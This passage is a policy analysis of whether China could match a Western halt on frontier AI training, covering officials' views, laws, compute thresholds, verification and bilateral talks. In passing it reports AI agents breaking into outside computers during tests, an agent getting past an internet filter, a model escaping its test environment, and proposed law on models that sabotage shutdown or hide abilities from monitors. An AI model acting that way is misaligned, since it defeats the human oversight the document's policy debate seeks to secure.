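2. **Cyberattack.** New models make it much easier to find software flaws and write malware. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign products.
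4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI cite national security to deny others advanced equipment.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, while the law lags behind the technology.
6. **War.** The side with better algorithms can find and strike targets more accurately.

The six do not include an AI system escaping human control. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* observes that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. This is partly explained by his job, since his ministry hunts spies and protects the Party's rule. A science minister might have ranked the risks differently.

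Chen's remedies included faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a law could help officials regulate training by closing the gap left by the research exemption in the Interim Measures. But Chen also called for more work on computing chips and software, so he evidently expected the law to accompany faster development.

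### What ministries and local governments are doing

The ministries do work on safety, but mostly the safety of products. Their May 2026 policy on AI agents covers loss of control during operation. Prothom Alo reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Nobody has published an official draft, so it is unclear whether the law would allow a halt to training.

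China backs its drive for growth with targets and money. The State Council's AI Plus plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its science section promotes automated research and development, a use that worries people who fear AI will speed up its own progress. China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and lower rents, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Some cities subsidise electricity or pay companies for each algorithm they register.

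Officials may see safety and growth as compatible. In January 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, described AI development as a flywheel in which innovation and applications drive each other, and argued that the industry could grow sustainably only with safety built into it. An official who thinks this way has a good reason to fix a dangerous model but would see a long halt as a failure of policy.

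### The reaction to the American slowdown calls

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging leading developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. Amodei wanted China to accept similar limits eventually, but he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and supported tighter controls on chip exports to China.

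Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. The reports differ on what he was answering. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* presents his words as criticism of the executives' calls. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo did not say in either account whether China would ever slow its own developers.

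State media were blunter. An editorial in China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It mainly objected that Americans had drafted the terms without China, and compared their proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said that China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

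Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party's People's Daily, focused on the executives' motives. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion and had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted its rivals to.

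The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei openly linked his proposal to keeping China behind. Ma's prediction looks weaker. According to Free Press Journal, Amodei and Altman had both said by the end of November that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Even if the executives were acting entirely in their own interests, their warnings about the technology could still be correct.

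TC260 seemed to think so. It released its framework with the warning about self-improving AI on the same day as the China Daily editorial. According to The News International, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Beijing therefore rejected Amodei's terms but accepted part of his diagnosis. The episode is good evidence that China will not join a pause designed to keep it in second place, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a different offer.

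### What Chinese scholars think

Some leading Chinese scientists have continued to issue warnings with foreign colleagues. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio and others in London. They warned in a joint statement that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They also called on countries to cooperate against such attacks and the misuse of biology.

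Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in September 2025 that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. She saw this competition to define the risks as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology, and didn't conclude that the risks were invented.

Three senior figures discussed the calls to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong, which the South China Morning Post covered in early December 2026. Amodei and Altman had published new essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. In his essay, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

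Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, opposed a general slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). But according to Free Press Journal, he would restrict systems that might exceed the limits their designers set or change their own goals.

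Gao's exception could cover a lot or very little. A large language model has no precise design limit, because its developers discover many of its abilities only after training. A system that designs a more capable successor might keep its original goals, so a narrow reading of the exception would not cover it. A broad reading would cover most automated AI research, which Chinese companies are also pursuing. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that these companies hope to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Regulators would have to turn Gao's idea into a test before they could use it to stop a developer.

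Xue Lan, the State Council adviser who moderated the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. He also said that self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber. If Xue is right, a rule that applies only once a system has started to rewrite its goals might take effect too late.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

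Aviation regulators also order halts. In March 2019 China became the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, one day after the aircraft's second fatal crash and two days before the United States. That precedent would support halting an AI model after an accident more than after a worrying laboratory result. It also involved a foreign company's product, so it is weaker evidence that Beijing would halt its own developers.

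None of the three speakers can set government policy, but Gao and Xue advise the people who do. Their remarks suggest that Beijing would consider a proposal to restrict a particular kind of system, but not one to slow all frontier development.

### Could a centralised state stop quickly?

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business may make it better able than Washington to respond to an AI disaster. He also thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, so his first claim is about Beijing's ability to act rather than its willingness.

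The suspension of Ant Group's share sale within days of a summons supports his view. Chinese leaders would not have to persuade a legislature or worry much that a court might overturn an order to halt development.

The difficulty is convincing China's leaders to order a halt in time. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a useful comparison. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. The authorities did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. Three days later, they sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. The government acted very quickly once the leadership had decided, but the virus had already been spreading for weeks.

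Anyone who reported a dangerous model might face similar pressure, especially if the model was a source of national pride. Managers would want to protect the company, and local officials the investment it brought. In the same Guardian report, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither the Chinese nor the American government appears prepared for a real loss of control.

The best answer to this objection is that Chinese leaders might learn of the danger from a foreign model before a Chinese developer reached the same point. Local officials in China can't hide an accident at an American company, and TC260 has already included several such cases in its framework.

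Even then, a halt that depends on an instruction from the top lasts only as long as the leaders want it to. If the economy weakened or a rival announced a breakthrough, they could quickly let training resume without repealing a law or explaining themselves.

### Does a country that is behind have less reason to stop?

Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and thinks Beijing won't put it at risk after spending years catching up with American models. On this view, a country in second place has the most to lose from a halt, which could keep it there permanently.

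China's lag behind the United States in AI depends on the measure. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. But in November the leading Chinese model scored 18 points below the leading American one on the Artificial Analysis index.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese developers were cautious about their chances of catching up with American companies. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20 percent, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the South China Morning Post. He said American companies had 10 to 100 times as much computing power and put much of it into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve existing customers.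 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, thought the gap might even be widening, because American companies had models they had not released.

These views make a halt by China alone look very unlikely, but a halt by both countries need not put China further behind. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind, both sides are progressing equally fast, and a halt lasts one year. China ends up 18 months behind if it stops alone, but remains six months behind if both stop, the same gap as if neither had stopped.

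If the United States is extending its lead because it has more chips, a joint halt would help China, because the gap would stop growing and Chinese chipmakers would have time to improve. A government that cared only about its relative position could still prefer that the United States stop alone, which gives Beijing a reason to delay its own halt.

China might also recover lost time more easily than the leader could. At the same conference, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce it within months, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). That would be harder if American companies published less or kept rivals from learning from their models' answers.

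Some Chinese experts don't think the most advanced model will decide who wins the AI competition. In Huanqiu, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described the competition as a marathon with a blurred finish line. He expects the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy to win, which he thinks requires public trust in AI's safety. Hospitals and factories could continue adopting existing models during a halt to frontier training. If the leadership shares Wu's view, it would have less to lose from a halt than Su's argument implies.

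The argument is therefore strong against a halt by China alone and much weaker against a joint one. It also holds only if the danger is small enough for being first to matter. A Chinese leader who believed the next model could escape human control would have little reason to want China to build it first.

### Would political fear lead to a halt sooner?

The Party might stop a model over a threat to political control well before scientists agreed that the model could cause a catastrophe. Chen put political security first in his essay, much of the CAC's filing test concerns political content, and the Cybersecurity Law sets harsher penalties for banned content than for mishandling a security incident. Officials also held back chatbots in 2023, when the main worry was what the chatbots might say.

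But regulators can usually deal with political content without pausing development. They can keep a chatbot offline or make its developer retrain it while work on the next model continues. The threat Chen described also came mainly from hostile forces using AI against China. Stopping Alibaba or DeepSeek wouldn't take American models away from those forces, and could leave China with weaker tools for detecting their propaganda. Fear of losing political control could therefore lead Beijing to develop AI faster.

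The argument is more convincing for a model that threatens the Party's power directly. A developer might build a system that could break into government networks or persuade millions of people, and officials might doubt that they could control the system or the company. The Party could see such a system as a rival even if it doubted that AI could cause human extinction. Its leaders showed with Ant that they will act against a powerful private company when they think it has escaped supervision.

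In that case the leadership could intervene early, on evidence that a panel of scientists would consider incomplete. However, it might decide that the model was in the wrong hands rather than too dangerous to build. Officials could put the developer under closer state control, or move its engineers and chips to a government project, where training would continue.

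## Could a Chinese halt match a Western one?

China would lose much less from a joint halt than from stopping alone, but no Western government has yet ordered a halt that Beijing could join. A matching pause starts in response to a comparable halt in another country and lasts as long as that halt does. Beijing would need to know what the other country's halt covered, how long it would last, and whether the other country was complying.

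### What there is to match

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from graded attempts. It held back its largest planned such run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past an internet filter, and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, according to reports by Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

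These pauses have no legal force. The companies choose what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders mostly learn about the pauses from the companies. OpenAI's two-week pause was also too short for China to match, since Chinese officials would barely have had time to call in their own developers before it ended.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, much as Article 2 of China's Interim Measures does. The Commission could therefore keep an American or Chinese model off the European market,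 but the developer could go on training its next model.

The US bill closest to a training halt is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

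The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has attracted more attention. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the homeland security secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting access or computing power. Inspectors could visit the site to check compliance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports fines of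 up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

The bill targets systems in use, but has a gap much like the one in China's filing procedure. According to Anadolu, it covers a company only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill may therefore not cover unreleased models. Yet Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that one of the models in the OpenAI incident that prompted the bill was unreleased.

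A third proposal goes beyond a pause. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

None of these bills is known to have passed either chamber by early December. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, and one Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. But President Trump could veto such a law, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

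### Where would a shared line fall?

If the two governments agreed to stop, they would have to say which training runs the halt covered. The obvious threshold is 10^26 FLOP, because both countries already know it. ChinaTalk points out that the figure in the draft export rules from China's Commerce Ministry also appears in California's frontier AI law and in a US export rule that Washington rescinded in May 2025.

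A halt on training above 10^26 FLOP would affect American companies well before Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that the largest released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Chinese companies could train models with five times as much compute before the agreement affected them. American companies would have to stop immediately. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times as much as the largest released Chinese models.

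The exemption would last until the largest Chinese runs reach 10^26 FLOP. That will take about 14 months if they grow fourfold each year, and more than two years if they only double each year, perhaps because of chip shortages.

Other thresholds would divide the two countries differently. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, that sum buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk.

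| Line | Where it comes from | Largest Chinese models | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Above | Above |
| About 6 × 10^25 FLOP | AI Kill Switch Act, at the assumed price | Below | Above |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law and China's draft export rules | Below | Above |

The European compute threshold would stop both Chinese and Western developers, but it is very low for a halt in 2026. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Today's largest Chinese models took about as much compute and are far more capable, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. Any fixed compute threshold would therefore let stronger models through every year.

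A threshold of two trillion parameters, as in the Chinese draft, would cover Kimi K3 and a few other Chinese models. American developers rarely publish their models' sizes, so Chinese officials could not tell which American models the threshold covered.

The two governments could instead cap training runs in each country at the size of that country's largest so far. American companies could then train up to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if Grok 4 were still the largest, and Chinese companies up to 2 × 10^25. The largest runs would stop growing in both countries at once, but Beijing would formally accept a limit 25 times lower than Washington's.

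### The same date or the same capability?

The same difficulty appears if the agreement is about capability instead of compute. Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind American ones and both countries agree to a one-year halt. If everyone stops on 1 January, the gap stays the same. If everyone stops at the same capability, the Americans stop on 1 January and the Chinese continue until they catch up on 1 May, which eliminates the American lead.

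Four months is a low estimate of the gap. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The 18-point difference between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in November and the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai also suggest a gap longer than four months. The table therefore includes a case in which China starts eight months behind. It also includes two cases in which Chinese developers progress at half the American rate, either because they lack chips or because they have no newer American work to learn from.

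| China's starting point | Halt on the same date | Halt at the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Four months behind, equal pace | Still four months behind | Catches up after four months, then stops |
| Four months behind, half pace | Still four months behind | Catches up after eight months, then stops |
| Eight months behind, half pace | Still eight months behind | Two months behind after a year, without ever stopping |

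In the last case, the United States would halt for a year and China would never have to. Congress would be unlikely to accept that, and it would contradict Amodei's proposal to keep democracies as far ahead as possible. A halt on the same date would preserve the American lead, which China's state media accused the American executives of wanting. The negotiators could compromise by having Chinese companies stop two months after the Americans.

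The choice also affects safety. If the halt began because an American model had escaped human control, letting Chinese companies build an equally capable model would create the same problem in China. A Chinese developer might also publish the model's weights. Stopping at the same capability makes sense only if the agreed level is well below the level that is dangerous.

A halt on the same date has a different weakness. Chinese officials would have to tell Alibaba and DeepSeek to stop at a level that American companies had passed months earlier, apparently without disaster. The officials would need convincing evidence that the danger lay just ahead.

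### What each side could check

Releases are easy to check because the CAC publishes its filings and anyone can see when a new chatbot opens to the public. But the national lists are slow. The list for September and October came out on 20 November, so a service filed on 1 September would have appeared 80 days later, although the provincial office might have announced it sooner. None of these lists covers models that companies use only internally.

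Company disclosures reveal more about training. Outsiders can count a model's parameters from its published weights and, if the developer also states how much data it used, estimate the training compute. Alibaba, however, has started to withhold the weights of its best models. Zhipu and MiniMax have to report their spending to investors, but their accounts appear months later and do not list individual training runs. American companies publish long safety reports but usually leave out the compute, and they also have unreleased models.

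Washington can learn something about China's computing capacity from chip sales. The American rule on overseas data centres, announced on 16 November, requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts US-based companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This should make it easier for US officials to see what Chinese companies rent in those countries. They know less about chips made in China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200. As Chinese developers switch to Huawei chips in domestic data centres, American sales records will cover a shrinking part of China's capacity.

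Electricity use helps to locate a large site but doesn't show what its computers are doing. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s and 44 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a building of that size, with its cooling equipment and power lines. But in a 500-megawatt data-centre complex, the run would account for only about 9 percent of the load. The rest of the power might be used to serve chatbots or train a shopping app's recommendation systems.

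Lowering the compute line makes a halt even harder to check from outside. A run of 10^25 FLOP over three months needs only about 3,200 H100s and less than 5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. The only compute line in the table that would bind both countries is therefore the hardest to check.

Inspectors could do better with access to the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the records came from a permitted run. The inspectors could verify this by repeating small parts of the training. The scheme would require a reliable list of who owned which chips, and equipment that neither side could secretly alter.

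Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors, or others whom foreigners trusted, into Alibaba's data centres, and Washington would have to do the same at OpenAI's. Both would worry about exposing trade secrets and military work. Engineers who reported a secret training run might be a better source in the meantime, but a Chinese engineer who told a foreign government would risk prosecution for spying.

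### When does each side stop only if it trusts the other?

Even good checks would leave some doubt. The table shows invented scores for the four possible outcomes, with the American score first and the Chinese second. It assumes both governments fear an unrestrained race enough to like a joint halt best, and that each likes stopping alone least.

| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
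| **The United States continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Washington thinks Beijing will really stop with probability *p*. For Washington, stopping scores 4 if Beijing stops and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 4*p*. Continuing scores 3 if Beijing stops and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Stopping is better only if *p* is above two thirds, and the same calculation applies to Beijing. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will stop, both will continue, although both would prefer a joint halt.

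If the reward for cheating (continuing while the other side stops) is 5 instead of 3, each government does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Trust no longer helps, because a government that was certain the other would stop would gain most by continuing.

Verification can restore the reason to stop, even if inspectors miss half of all violations. Suppose they have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret training run early, and that when they do, the other side resumes training and both score 2. Cheating on a partner that has stopped then scores 3.5 on average, less than the 4 for keeping the agreement. The side that stopped also averages 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats, because it may be able to resume in time. With these scores, each side should again stop if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to do so.

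All of this depends on both leaders preferring a joint halt to a race. WLRN reports that Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he believes that, he would rank a joint halt below a race he expects to win, and better inspections would not change his mind. Xi has warned about AI more seriously but has not said he would accept a halt of any kind.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

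The two governments have had a formal place to discuss these questions since September 2026, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue in New York during a round of trade talks. On 21 September, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the dialogue had taken place within the countries' trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would stay there, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

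Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington. The two governments published similar texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

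The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text doesn't use it. If the two governments agreed to halt "superintelligence", one could take that to mean stopping all advanced models while the other took it to mean stopping some future, more powerful system.

The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not repeat Trump's claim about China's position.

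On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism followed the American preference for a narrow agreement on safety and warnings. China had previously argued for broader international rules, including on ethics. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In Xinhua's fuller account, he also tied the dialogue to building a stable relationship between the two countries. He did not say whether China had changed its approach.

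The White House announcement after the summit did not specify when the channel would start or which incidents and information it would cover, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

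On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for a halt because each government would have some idea of what the other's results meant.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated his call for human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written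 statement from the talks, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A written promise to stop training is a long way off if the two sides won't put even this modest promise in writing.

The governments then set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No result was publicly known by early December. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

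The link to trade helps because Bessent and He Lifeng have direct access to their leaders, which few AI officials have. But it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule two days before the Shenzhen meeting. A halt that depended on this channel would need it to keep working when relations were at their worst.

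### Which partial match is nearest?

Of the possible agreements, a shared definition of an AI incident is the closest to being reached, because the channel can't work properly without one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests an alert might follow when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He says both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for alerting each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

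China already meets part of Triolo's first condition because it requires serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within four hours. The Kill Switch Act would add a reporting duty in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. The thresholds also differ widely. A loss of 100 million yuan, or about $15 million, puts an incident in China's highest category, while the American bill's economic threshold is $100 million. An AI attack that caused $30 million in damage would therefore fall in China's highest category but might not meet the bill's economic threshold.

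The American bill covers a model that sabotages a shutdown command or hides its abilities, even if it has caused no damage, while the Chinese rules mostly don't cover such cases. Negotiators could write a definition that combines the Chinese damage threshold with the American list of behaviours. It should cover both the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and Kimi K3's escape from its test environment in Britain, so neither government could say that the definition was aimed only at its own companies.

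Such a definition would not stop anyone's training, but it would give both governments an agreed fact to act on and require little of either. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear. A common list of incidents would probably fit within that limit.

A paired release halt is harder but conceivable. After a serious incident, each government could hold back new frontier models for, say, 90 days while testers checked them for the same fault. The CAC could delay filings at home, and officials could informally tell companies not to publish weights or launch abroad. The US government has no general power to block a release, but it has used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Asianet Newsable reports. Developers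 might also agree to wait if the president asked. Each side could check that the other was complying by watching for new products.

Chinese companies went through a longer release halt in 2023 and kept developing their models during it. If developers did the same again, both countries might end the 90 days with more dangerous systems than they had at the start. So a paired release halt would be worthwhile mainly if the danger came from public use, for example a model that helped amateurs hack into hospitals.

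A paired training halt is the furthest from being achievable. It would need an agreed limit on training, a way to inspect data centres, and two leaders who wanted it, and none of these exists yet. If the halt were permanent or open-ended, each side's incentive to cheat would also grow over time.

A very short halt would need much less. If both countries stopped for four weeks after an accident, a company that secretly continued would gain at most four weeks, and much of a large training run would still lie ahead of it. The leaders could accept that risk without inspectors. OpenAI has shown that a developer can suspend training at short notice, and Beijing could probably instruct its main developers directly within days. Both governments would rely on informal pressure instead of law, and would have four weeks to decide whether they trusted each other enough to extend the halt.
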